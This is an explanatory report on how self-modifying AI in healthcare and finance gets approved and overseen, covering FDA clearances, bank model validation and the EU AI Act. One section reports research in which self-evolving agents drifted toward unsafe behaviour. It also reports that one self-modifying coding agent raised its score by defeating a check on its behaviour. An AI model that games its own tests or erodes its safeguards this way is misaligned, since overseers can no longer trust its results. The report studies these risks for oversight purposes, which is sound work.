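# Safety of self-modifying AI in healthcare and finance

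## Background: how high-risk systems are approved and who decides

Medicine and finance use artificial intelligence for work in which an error can injure a patient, deny an applicant credit or allow money laundering. A named person or organisation must normally review evidence about such a system and approve it before it is used. This practice developed around software that stays the same until its maker releases a new version. A self-modifying system, however, changes the parts of itself that determine its later behaviour, such as its instructions, memory or code, without a person writing the change.

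Self-modifying systems are still largely a research matter in both healthcare and finance. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 studies, treats self-improvement in the clinic as an aspiration and not yet a solved capability. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) tested a self-modifying credit system, but only in simulation and on synthetic data. The ordinary route to approval is far better established. A program that reads lung scans and a pipeline that screens credit applicants show how it works.

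### A program that reads lung scans

Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI marks possible nodules (small growths that may or may not be cancer) on chest CT scans. In the United States, a program of this kind needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, which cleared this one on 27 May 2026 (FDA, 2026).

The approval route starts with a stated purpose, and Fujifilm's is narrow. Its program helps radiologists find nodules while they read lung cancer screening scans. It must not be used without the original images, or to tell benign growths from malignant ones.

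Fujifilm then had to produce evidence for that purpose. It collected 300 scans from three regions of the United States, 100 with at least one nodule and 200 without, and used the majority view of three thoracic radiologists as the correct answer for each. Fifteen other radiologists read every scan twice, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well readers distinguish scans with nodules from those without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It rose from 0.768 without the program to 0.835 with it, and reading time fell by about 46 seconds per scan. On its own, the program found 78.3% of the nodules and made an average of 0.76 false marks per scan.

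These results are good evidence for the patients in the study but weaker evidence for others. Fujifilm's own table lists 141 of the 300 patients as White and five as Black, and records no race for the other 154, though the company calls the group racially diverse.

Fujifilm also ran engineering tests against its own pass/fail criteria and recorded that the program passed them all. The FDA independently assessed whether the program was "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, a lung-scan reader called ClearRead CT. It concluded that it was, in a letter under the name of Lu Jiang, an assistant director in its radiology office. This decision is a clearance, since the FDA reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding route, but both are recorded decisions that let a product onto the market.

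The letter also lists duties that continue after the FDA's decision. Fujifilm must report injuries and other adverse events. It must also review, approve and document design changes, including those too small to go back to the FDA. The FDA therefore decides on the first version and the larger changes, while the manufacturer, usually through its quality unit, approves the rest.

In the European Union, a notified body must examine the maker's evidence for most devices above the lowest risk class before they can carry the CE mark. Notified bodies are private organisations that governments have authorised to certify products. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) note in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that an update there may require a new assessment and certificate.

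A second US example shows what changing an algorithm can involve. BriefCase-Triage, from the Israeli company Aidoc, alerts doctors to suspected blood clots in the lungs on scans that include the lungs. The FDA had already cleared an earlier version. Aidoc described the new one as identical in most aspects and said the main difference was the algorithm's performance, though the new version also covered a wider range of scans. The company still ran a new study on 498 cases from six American sites, none of them used in training, and three senior radiologists determined which scans showed clots. The goal was 80% for both sensitivity (the share of real clots that the program flags) and specificity (the share of clot-free scans that it leaves alone). The program reached 91.7% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity, and the FDA cleared the new version under its own number in February 2025.

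The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had passed 1,300 by December 2025, and 1,039 of them were for radiology, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

### A pipeline that screens credit applicants

Akhtyamov's credit case is a chain of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can call other software. One agent deals with the client, one underwrites the loan, and others handle compliance and legal questions. The most important step here is a compliance screen. It receives applicants whose names have matched a list of officially designated persons, of politicians, or of people with bad press, along with the chain of companies through which somebody owns the applicant. It then returns either "flag" or "clear". Under the starting rule, it flags a case when the match is of a relevant type and the stake held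 through the first company in the ownership chain is at least 25%.

The simulation used a fixed rule with some random error in place of the language model. The results therefore bear on the controls around such a pipeline, but they don't show how well a real language model would do the screening.

In the United States, banks usually decide for themselves whether a model is fit for use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, sets out the usual steps for statistical models. Developers first state the model's purpose clearly and test whether it works as intended. Validation follows, generally before first use, and monitoring continues for as long as the bank relies on the model. Throughout, the regulators look for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know the subject, are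 independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get changes made. In a large bank, these people are typically a separate team of validators.

This route differs from the medical one in two ways. The validators may work for the bank that wants to use the model, so their independence depends on the bank's reporting lines and incentives. A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validation is complete, provided that it limits the use or monitors it more closely. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank that wanted to run Akhtyamov's pipeline would have to decide the steps under its own policies.

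### The release decision and the case decision

The FDA's letter and the bank's validation record both give a release decision, which determines whether anyone may use a particular version of a system. A case decision concerns one patient, applicant, claim or trade, and many thousands of case decisions may depend on one release decision.

Different people approve the program and decide whether to act on its findings, and they look at different evidence. A radiologist can dismiss a nodule that Synapse has marked but has no say over the next version of the program, and the FDA official who signs the clearance letter will never see that patient's scan.

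The clinician's decision on each case is a real safeguard in both medical products. Synapse on its own missed more than a fifth of the nodules in its test, so the radiologist also has to check the areas it did not mark. Aidoc reports that only 22.2% of BriefCase-Triage's alerts would be correct, assuming clots are much rarer than in its test set, where about half the patients had one. The FDA's clearance therefore leaves clinicians responsible for viewing the full images.

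The phrase "a human has the final say" can refer to either the release decision or the case decision, and writers on oversight do not always distinguish the two. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use the term "human-in-command" for people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives, which sounds like the release decision. However, their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, which is much closer to a case decision. A hospital could have someone review predictions in this way and still have nobody who decides which version of the system is running.

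Decisions on individual cases also differ in how much a person does. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the system's outputs and can correct them before they take effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of a human on the loop is a system that processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person.

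The FDA draws much the same distinction in its glossary of digital health terms, which is educational and has no legal force. The glossary places products on a spectrum from assistive to autonomous. An assistive tool might show a radiologist where an abnormality could be, while an autonomous one might identify normal X-rays and write the reports with no radiologist involved. Zhu and colleagues similarly divide medical agents into three levels: assisted, where a clinician confirms every decision; cooperative, where the agent plans and carries out more of the work but a clinician reviews the result; and fully autonomous, where a person hears only about exceptions. They judge that no current system fully reaches the third level.

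One system can combine both arrangements. In Akhtyamov's simulated pipeline, an analyst reviews every applicant the screen flags but only 5% of those it clears, so the analyst is in the loop for flags and, at best, on the loop for clearances. As a result, bank staff see nearly all of the screen's wrong flags but very few of its wrong clearances. A system that learned from the errors they noticed would have the same imbalance in its training data.

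### What the verdict covers

A release decision applies to a version, so it matters what a version contains. A modern AI system is built around a trained model, whose weights are the numbers that determine its outputs. Synapse's model, for example, is a neural network that Fujifilm trained on chest scans. A system built on a language model also has a harness, which consists of the instructions, tool calls, memory and control code around the model. The weights and harness, together with any other rules and thresholds, make up the system's operational logic, meaning everything that determines how it acts. In the credit pipeline, the 25% ownership threshold is part of the harness, so raising it to 40% would change which applicants get flagged without changing any weights.

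A locked system's logic stays fixed in use until a person releases a new version. The FDA contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model keeps adapting to new data, so the same scan may produce different outputs before and after an update. Validation means testing whether a version is fit for its stated use and recording the evidence. For example, Fujifilm's study with fifteen radiologists provides evidence about the version they used.

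Performance can drift, or change over time, even when a system is locked. Drift can begin in the system or in its surroundings. For example, an unchanged program may do worse after a hospital buys new scanners or starts to serve an older population. This is one reason monitoring continues after release. If the system is also changing, the cause of drift is harder to find because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, neither the system nor its surroundings offers a stable point of comparison.

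The usual remedy for a bad change is rollback, which means restoring an earlier approved version. This works only if somebody has kept that version and can restore all of it. Akhtyamov notes that a bank whose pipeline rents its language model from an outside provider can restore its own harness exactly and still get different behaviour if the provider has changed the model.

The ordinary route allows changes but handles them one at a time. Carvalho and colleagues count 1,678 devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding route by the end of 2024, and 53,315 supplements, which manufacturers file when a change affects a device's safety or effectiveness. That is about 32 supplements per device. (The article prints the average as 3177, apparently without its decimal point.) People made those changes, and a manufacturer could prepare evidence for each one.

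A self-modifying system can produce candidates much faster. In Akhtyamov's main experiment, the software proposed 7,449 changes over 90 runs, or about 83 in each run, over some 3,450 alerts. Most never took effect, but every one that did created a new version. He argues that bank supervisors expect a definite version of a model that somebody owns, has tested and has approved, and that a system that keeps rewriting itself gives them no such version to review. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, that the system treating patients is no longer the one somebody validated earlier. The radiologist or analyst may still make every case decision, but with a version on which nobody has made a release decision.

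## What a self-modifying system changes in itself

Researchers usually call self-modifying systems "self-improving" or "self-evolving". "Self-modifying" is a more neutral term, since a system can also change itself for the worse.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, define such changes exactly. They describe an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

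Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness, which they call the scaffold and divide into instructions, memory, tools and control logic. While it works on a task, the agent also holds a temporary state, such as its current plan, which it normally discards when the task ends. Self-improvement is then an update:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

E is the material the agent's own runs produce, such as records of past cases, critiques, test results or proposed edits. U is the procedure that turns this material into a lasting change to the weights or the harness. A change therefore counts as self-modification only if it comes from the agent's own activity and outlasts the task. A chatbot that uses a patient's earlier answers during one conversation has not modified itself, because it has changed only its temporary state.

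The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside components such as teacher models and automatic evaluators, provided that the self-improvement loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction. Zhu and colleagues expect the agent to produce the learning signal, apply the update and evaluate the result. Both definitions seem to exclude an agent that drafts a new rule and waits for a doctor to accept it. For questions about approval, it makes more sense to include that agent, because the doctor is judging a change that no person wrote.

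Many changes in an AI system's performance have causes other than self-modification. When Aidoc replaced the algorithm in BriefCase-Triage, the company decided to make a new version, tested it and sent it to the FDA. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, so this kind of retraining differs from self-modification in who starts the change and who decides to release it. If a company set up software that retrained a model every night on the day's cases and installed the result automatically, the system would be modifying itself, even though people had built the software.

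A supplier's update to a rented language model also changes how a system behaves, but another company made the change. Drift can occur without any change to the system. Staff who see accuracy fall cannot tell the cause from the results alone, so they need a record of what changed and who or what changed it.

### How the loop works

A self-modifying system usually works in a loop. It collects examples of its own failures and successes, proposes a change, tests it, adopts it and starts again. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic agent that works this way and tests it on 915 simulated consultations based on real clinical cases. The agent starts with little more than the patient's main complaint. It questions a program that plays the patient, orders tests from another program, and submits a diagnosis. A separate language model scores the diagnosis from 0 to 100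 against the correct answer, and the total price of the questions and tests is calculated from a cost table.

After each case, a grader program reads the full transcript. It gives each question or test a label, such as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or critical error, and a short reason. The labels are necessary because a poor final score does not show which of the agent's actions caused it.

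Another program, the evolver, turns the labels into edits. It may turn a useful question into a general rule, such as asking every patient with a scalp lump whether it was there at birth, or a wasteful test into a warning. It also saves notes on individual actions, good and bad. The new rules and notes take effect with the next patient, and the loop repeats without ever changing the weights.

Systems differ in how they test a proposed change. He and colleagues limit the number of rules, merge or remove those that the grader has rarely cited, and exclude details that would identify a case. These limits keep the list of rules short and general, but they do not show that a new rule improves diagnosis. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) describes a clinical agent that checks each memory change in a separate stage before it takes effect. The software checks that the change contains no leaked answers, complies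 with safety rules, has supporting evidence and can be replayed. It then publishes the result as the next snapshot of the memory. This gives a reviewer a definite version to examine, although the developers do not claim that passing these checks makes the agent clinically safe.

He and colleagues report better diagnoses at lower cost than with other agents that learn from experience. However, learning is easier in their simulation than it would be in a clinic. Immediately after every case, the agent receives a score based on the correct diagnosis. When the case file doesn't answer a question, the program playing the patient invents an answer that fits the correct diagnosis, so its answers may be more informative than a real patient's.

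Feedback in a hospital would be slower and less complete. Zhu and colleagues note that software can immediately check whether a reported tumour size matches the outline on the scan, or whether a report has all its required fields. Pathology may take days or months to confirm a diagnosis, and outcomes such as survival also take long to observe and have many causes. An agent that learned only from the quick checks could get better at passing them without getting better at medicine, for example by filling every field of a report with boilerplate.

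### Which parts can change

Ren and colleagues divide changes into those to the harness and those to the weights. Harness changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes need more computing and affect the model's behaviour more broadly. Programmers normally review a change as a "diff", a list of the lines added, removed or altered. This works for most harness changes, but a diff of the weights isn't useful to a reviewer.

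Memory is the most mature area of medical work on self-modification, according to Zhu and colleagues. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) tested a doctor agent that saves short rules after simulated outpatient visits. A rule might recommend a question for a certain set of symptoms or warn against a past mistake. Before a later decision, the software adds the three most relevant rules to the model's input. Zhang let the agent build up its memory over 500 cases, then compared it with a version without memory on 200 new ones. The agent with memory took 0.915 fewer turns per case and scored 0.0483 higher overall.

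The overall score, U, combines quality and cost:

U = 0.6S − 0.2(T/10) − 0.1(E/3) − 0.1R

S is the quality of the diagnosis, evidence and treatment plan, T is the number of turns, E is the number of tests requested, and R is the share of those requests that returned nothing. The saved turns add about 0.018 to the score, so more than a third of the improvement came from shorter consultations rather than better answers. The agent also kept adding to its memory during the 200 test cases, so the result covers a series of slightly different versions, and a hospital could not identify any one of them as the version Zhang tested.

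A reviewer can read new memory entries as a list, but it is harder to know which three the software will retrieve for a particular patient, especially because the memory in Zhang's system has no size limit.

Changes to instructions are probably the easiest to review. EvoClinician keeps its instructions as a fixed base text followed by a list of short rules, so a doctor could read a new rule and judge whether it is medically sound. The doctor would still have to check how it interacts with the older rules.

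An agent can also change its tools and workflow, meaning the programs it calls and the order of its steps. *Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* (2026) presents MACRO, an agent that uses other programs to interpret medical images. When its final answer is correct, MACRO saves the sequence of tools it used and counts how often each run of consecutive steps has occurred. Runs that recur can become new combined tools. A reviewer could read a combined tool as a list of named steps. But the list shows only part of the change, because training also rewards the model for using the combined tools, which changes its weights.

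Changes to code can go further, because code controls everything else in the harness. The best-known example is the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), built on language models with frozen weights. The agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an existing version of the agent, which read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The software then tested the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it could still edit code. It tested the most promising versions on 200 tasks. It discarded versions that did not run or could no longer edit code, and archived the rest as possible starting points for later rounds.

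The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent's changes to itself included a more precise file editor and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the rewriting and could not benefit from the improvements. Gains in that run levelled off quickly, which suggests that self-modification contributed to the result.

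Two of the versions that led to the best agent performed worse than the ones they came from. Keeping weak versions helped the search, but a hospital or bank using this method would have to keep them away from patients and customers. The archive helps with oversight because it records every code change and the version it came from. A programmer can read each change as an ordinary diff, though a dangerous one may not stand out. Zhu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a pathology agent that removes one of its own cross-checks. Its reports would still look complete, but a serious misclassification could go undetected. They add that medical work on self-modifying code has barely begun.

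A system can also change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new document, for example, the model may restate it in several ways and choose settings for the training run. Training on this material changes the weights permanently. The researchers teach the model to write better material by rewarding it when the updated model performs better. Zhu and colleagues present SEAL as a medical example, but Zweiger and colleagues describe it as a general method.

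A reviewer could read the training material that SEAL produces and compute the difference between the old and new weights. But that difference would be a very long list of numbers, and a doctor could not tell from it which diagnoses had changed. The only practical way to find out is to test the new model. Average scores may not be enough, because a model that trains on its own output can gradually lose the ability to handle rare cases. Zhu and colleagues warn that a radiology agent might stop considering an uncommon tumour while its overall accuracy barely changed. They recommend choosing a fixed set of rare test cases before the self-training begins.

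### What experiments show about harm

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm from changes agents make to their own weights, memory, tools and workflow. They call self-modification "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and harmful results. Ordinary attempts to improve performance can cause it, even without an attacker.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in its input. A second experiment gave the model 40 short cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and user feedback followed by a new request. To test workflow changes, the researchers let a program called AFlow rearrange an agent's steps over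 20 rounds to improve its coding scores. They also tried simple fixes, such as telling the model to treat memories as references and make its own decision.

| What changed | Measure | Before or without the change | After the change | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past feedback, average across models | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
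| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory results are strong evidence that stored text can change how a model behaves, because the weights stayed the same. In one medical case with a history that favoured reassurance, the model responded to a person who had been shot by comforting them and suggesting deep breathing. But the researchers wrote the histories for the 40 cases themselves, so the 71.8% shows how models respond to a misleading memory and is little evidence of how often an agent in a clinic would build one up.

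Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. A monthly safety check could easily miss a change that starts with one case.

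Harm from weight changes built up more slowly. The safety scores of two models declined gradually over 200 steps of training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

To test how agents create and use tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, while the second called for a similar tool in a setting where security mattered. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, with GPT-4o the highest at 76%. Sometimes the new tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent made a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other personal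 details from customer data and later used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could have identified the patients. The unsafe rates have no baseline for comparison, so they show that agents make and use insecure tools but not that the agents became less safe.

The agents were even worse at checking tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of these copies. That model refused 69.0% when it was told to assess safety first.

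The workflow result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on human review. AFlow's final workflow made three attempts at each task and then combined them into one answer. The selection step could favour a more detailed answer even when the details made it more dangerous. A test with malicious requests revealed the problem, but a reviewer reading a list of the changes would probably have approved them because they look harmless and even sensible.

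Tests can also fail if the system can interfere with them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one version of the self-modifying coding agent raised its score by defeating a check on its behaviour.

Most of these experiments involved coding agents, and none took place in a hospital or bank. They show that self-modification can weaken safety in several ways, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how likely this is with its own system. The fixes helped wherever researchers tried them, but none restored the original level of safety in the cases where that level was available for comparison.

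### What is in use

Medical AI on the market is generally locked. A company with duties like those in Fujifilm's clearance letter cannot easily sell a program that redesigns itself between reviews.

Self-modifying clinical agents remain research systems. EvoClinician and MedEvoEval use simulated patients, and MACRO learns from cases with known answers. Zhu and colleagues find that commercial activity is concentrated in clinical note-taking and triage, where the benefits are immediate and the liability is limited. They describe deployment but do not name a self-evolving product in clinical use.

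Ren and colleagues write that self-improving agents are moving from prototypes to deployed systems. The applications they review are in software engineering, web navigation, games, scientific discovery, robotics and general computer use. Progress in these fields makes medical and financial uses more likely, but it is not evidence that such uses already exist.

There is less published work on finance. Akhtyamov's credit pipeline is a simulation, and the finance cases in Shao and colleagues' study are short, hand-written scenarios. In another study, He and colleagues suggest that their method could help an agent choose data, run checks and propose transactions within a budget, but they did not test this.

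A hospital or bank could have such a system even if no deployments have been published. Staff might, for example, turn on a memory feature in a general-purpose assistant without thinking of it as self-modification.

### A note after each patient

Suppose an agent in a clinic writes itself a note after each appointment and can read its notes at later ones. Its weights, instructions and code have not changed since the clinic approved it, but it is not obvious whether its operational logic has changed.

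One could argue that a clinic's agent hasn't changed when it adds to its notes, because the clinic approved an agent that keeps notes, and the rules for writing and retrieving them are still the same. On this view, the notes are only data, like blood results. A locked program can read a medical record that grows every week, and nobody would say that each new entry creates a new version of the program.

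This argument works for some notes. If the agent records that a patient is allergic to penicillin and reads the note only when that patient returns, it is keeping a medical record. The note outlasts the task, which is the criterion Ren and colleagues use to separate lasting changes from temporary ones, but it does not affect how the agent treats anyone else.

EvoClinician's notes, by contrast, work much like instructions. Each one records the clinical situation, what the agent did, what it learned and how the grader rated the action. The agent retrieves the note when a later patient presents in a similar way. Shao and colleagues' results support treating such notes as instructions. Their models gave many unsafe responses with the stored histories and none without them, and telling the models that memories were only for reference did not solve the problem. Because such notes help determine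 how the agent acts, they are part of its operational logic.

A note that only states a fact about one patient can still change how an agent treats others. "This patient's chest pain passed after reassurance" becomes a precedent if the agent retrieves it for the next patient with chest pain. A clinic could prevent this by allowing the agent to retrieve each note only for the patient it describes. Otherwise, as notes accumulate, the agent may be a different version by the end of the day.

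## When a change ends an approval

A different version does not always need a new approval. Fujifilm can correct a spelling mistake in its program's menu without going back to the FDA. The case against letting self-modifying systems keep their approvals therefore needs more than the fact that they change. It has three premises:

1. An approval rests on evidence about one version of a system.
2. A modification can alter the behaviour that the evidence covered.
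3. An approval is good only for behaviour that the evidence covers.

If these are true, an approval does not carry over to a modified version until somebody has new evidence.

The argument that a change can end an approval is stronger when it is about evidence than when it is about identity. Zhu and colleagues argue from identity, saying that the system treating patients is no longer the validated one. Taken literally, that reasoning would also end an approval over a corrected spelling mistake, since even that makes the program slightly different. The argument from evidence also explains how, as Zhu and colleagues worry, a safety problem or unfair treatment of some patients could appear after certification with nobody clearly responsible for it.

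### How well the premises hold up

Approvals rest mostly on evidence about one version of a product. The fifteen radiologists in Fujifilm's study all used the same program. But the FDA also relied on a comparison with a different product, ClearRead CT, so regulators already let evidence about one system support a decision about another if someone has shown that the two are similar enough. Notified bodies in the EU also examine a manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and changing products. Evidence about those procedures remains useful when a new version comes out, but it is less useful when the product changes itself, because the people who follow the procedures are no longer making the changes.

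The premise that a modification can alter behaviour has good experimental support. For example, Shao and colleagues found that stored text alone can make a model's responses less safe. Some modifications clearly can't alter behaviour, such as a new menu font in a program that marks nodules. Changes to a neural network's weights are harder to judge because only testing can reveal their effects.

The premise that approval extends only as far as the evidence is true almost by definition, at least for approvals that are supposed to rest on evidence. The argument shows only that the old evidence is not enough to judge a modified system, which may well be better than the approved one. How much new evidence is needed depends on the change. A file comparison may be enough to confirm that staff have restored an old version correctly, while a new algorithm like Aidoc's may need a full study.

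### Small changes and approved processes

Most changes are probably immaterial, and regulators already allow manufacturers to make minor changes on their own authority, but somebody still has to work out which changes are minor. An engineer who writes a change knows what it is for and which parts of the program it touches. When a system writes the change, nobody starts with that knowledge. Akhtyamov's software proposed 7,449 changes, so even if 99% of them had been harmless, a reviewer would have needed to find the roughly 74 that weren't. A change's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. Shao and colleagues found that a sensible-looking new workflow made an agent much less likely to refuse malicious requests.

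Another objection is that a regulator could approve the process that makes the changes instead of each result. In Ren and colleagues' notation, that process is U, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into lasting changes. This is reasonable if U stays fixed and has clear limits. Predetermined change control plans, covered in the next section, give the idea a legal form.

Approving the update process, U, works less well if the system can also change U. Each new version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could write later versions, so an approval of the process would have gone out of date just as an approval of the product would, because the thing approved had changed.

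### Should clinical AI have a licence?

Another objection is that doctors also learn after they qualify. A cardiologist can read about a new trial and start prescribing differently without asking the licensing board first. Several health policy researchers in the United States want clinical AI to be overseen in a similar way.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has mostly applied its device rules to AI tools with narrow, well-defined tasks. Language models that support diagnosis and treatment are much broader. Under the licensing proposal, a developer would obtain a licence for the underlying language model, with a set scope of practice. The model would have to meet minimum standards and complete a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses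 instead*.

"Digital boards" would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, require patches or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke its licence. According to a table from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

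*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a related proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, published in *JAMA Health Forum*. They argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction with a generative AI tool before it goes on sale. They suggest certification exams, supervision similar to a medical residency, and retraining and recertification over time. The FDA or a new public-private board could run this system.

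Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more detailed plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman applied it to a primary care system for a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, and the system would be monitored throughout. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme.

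These plans are still proposals. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs, although a Penn LDI article on the state's experiment describes the legal position as unsettled. The FDA floated its own exam-based approach in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

A general-purpose clinical agent, like a general practitioner, will meet a wider range of patients than any exam can cover. Licensing boards address this for doctors by combining exams with supervised practice and later discipline, and the same combination makes sense for agents. A limited scope of practice also helps, because it gives a hospital a clear reason to stop an agent that starts doing work outside it.

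The comparison with doctors is weaker when it comes to change. Society lets doctors learn without approval partly because it has no alternative. Nobody can pause a doctor's learning, test next month's version of her on 500 cases overnight, or restore last year's version. A developer can do all of this with software if it keeps the necessary copies, so doctors' freedom is a poor reason to give software the same freedom.

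Doctors also tend to change gradually, while software can change suddenly, as the customer service agent did in Shao and colleagues' simulation. A doctor's habits mainly affect their own patients, but an update to a widely used model could reach every clinic that uses it at once.

The main point of the argument from versions is that old evidence stops being enough. A licence that expires after a year or two is consistent with this, but it requires new evidence at intervals instead of after each change. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the system changes. An agent that saw 20 patients a day for 250 working days a year and saved one note per patient would add 5,000 notes between annual renewals.

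A licence for a base model would not cover the notes, rules and tools that an agent adds at a particular clinic. Bergman's version, which ties the licence to a scope and setting, fits self-modifying systems better. He also wants each health system to test the software on its own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital.

### The EU AI Act's test

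The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) sets out the conditions:

- The change comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
- As a result, the change either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

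The timing condition excludes work before release, such as training the first version. The definition does not restrict who makes the change, so a system's changes to itself can count. It also covers the whole AI system, so a new rule in the harness can be a substantial modification even if the weights stay the same.

Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning only if the provider has determined them in advance and documented them. This suggests that a developer cannot claim to have foreseen every change merely because it designed the system to modify itself. If it could, the definition would cover almost nothing.

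The compliance condition is broad. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A change only has to "affect" compliance, which it can do without breaking a rule. Even an improvement could meet the condition, for example if it means the accuracy figures in the instructions are no longer correct.

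In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) propose a more specific test, under which retraining is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. They present this as their own interpretation while standards are still missing. The test gives reviewers a written baseline but does not specify how large a change in performance must be to count.

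Khan and Saeed's worked example is a symptom-checking tool built on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the tool starts to rank and escalate patients differently, although nobody at the clinic has changed it. Khan and Saeed would classify this as a substantial modification, retest the tool and return to the last validated version in the meantime.

The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system can start doing something new without any change to these documents, so this condition is harder to apply than it appears.

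The definition has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements it refers to have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include scoring individuals' creditworthiness. For AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, it postponed them until 2 August 2028.

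A new assessment will usually involve a notified body if the system is a medical device that is high-risk under the Act. The provider of a credit-scoring system will check its own compliance. Akhtyamov's compliance screen would probably fall outside the credit-scoring entry, because it examines companies and their owners for legal risk and does not score an individual's ability to repay.

Systems on the market before the relevant date don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. According to a recital in the original Act, "significant change" here means much the same as "substantial modification". A self-modifying product could therefore lose this exemption because of a change that nobody at the company decided to make.

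### EU device law and its mismatch with the AI Act

Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has its own rules on changes. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For many other devices, the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality management system, and the manufacturer must tell it about any plan to substantially change that system or the range of devices it covers.

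The phrase "significant change" has a narrower role. Manufacturers can keep selling some older devices under certificates from before the MDR, as long as they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. Official guidance, MDCG 2020-3, generally treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not an ordinary bug fix. Khan and Saeed note that this guidance covers only these older certificates, and that nothing in device law corresponds directly to the AI Act's "substantial modification".

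The two laws can therefore treat the same change differently. Suppose an update stops a program from recording which version produced each result. This could affect compliance with the AI Act's logging requirement, but device law might treat the update as minor if the program still reads scans exactly as before. Conversely, a manufacturer's plan for changing an algorithm could keep the change outside the AI Act's definition, but the notified body might still have to approve it under the MDR if it could affect performance.

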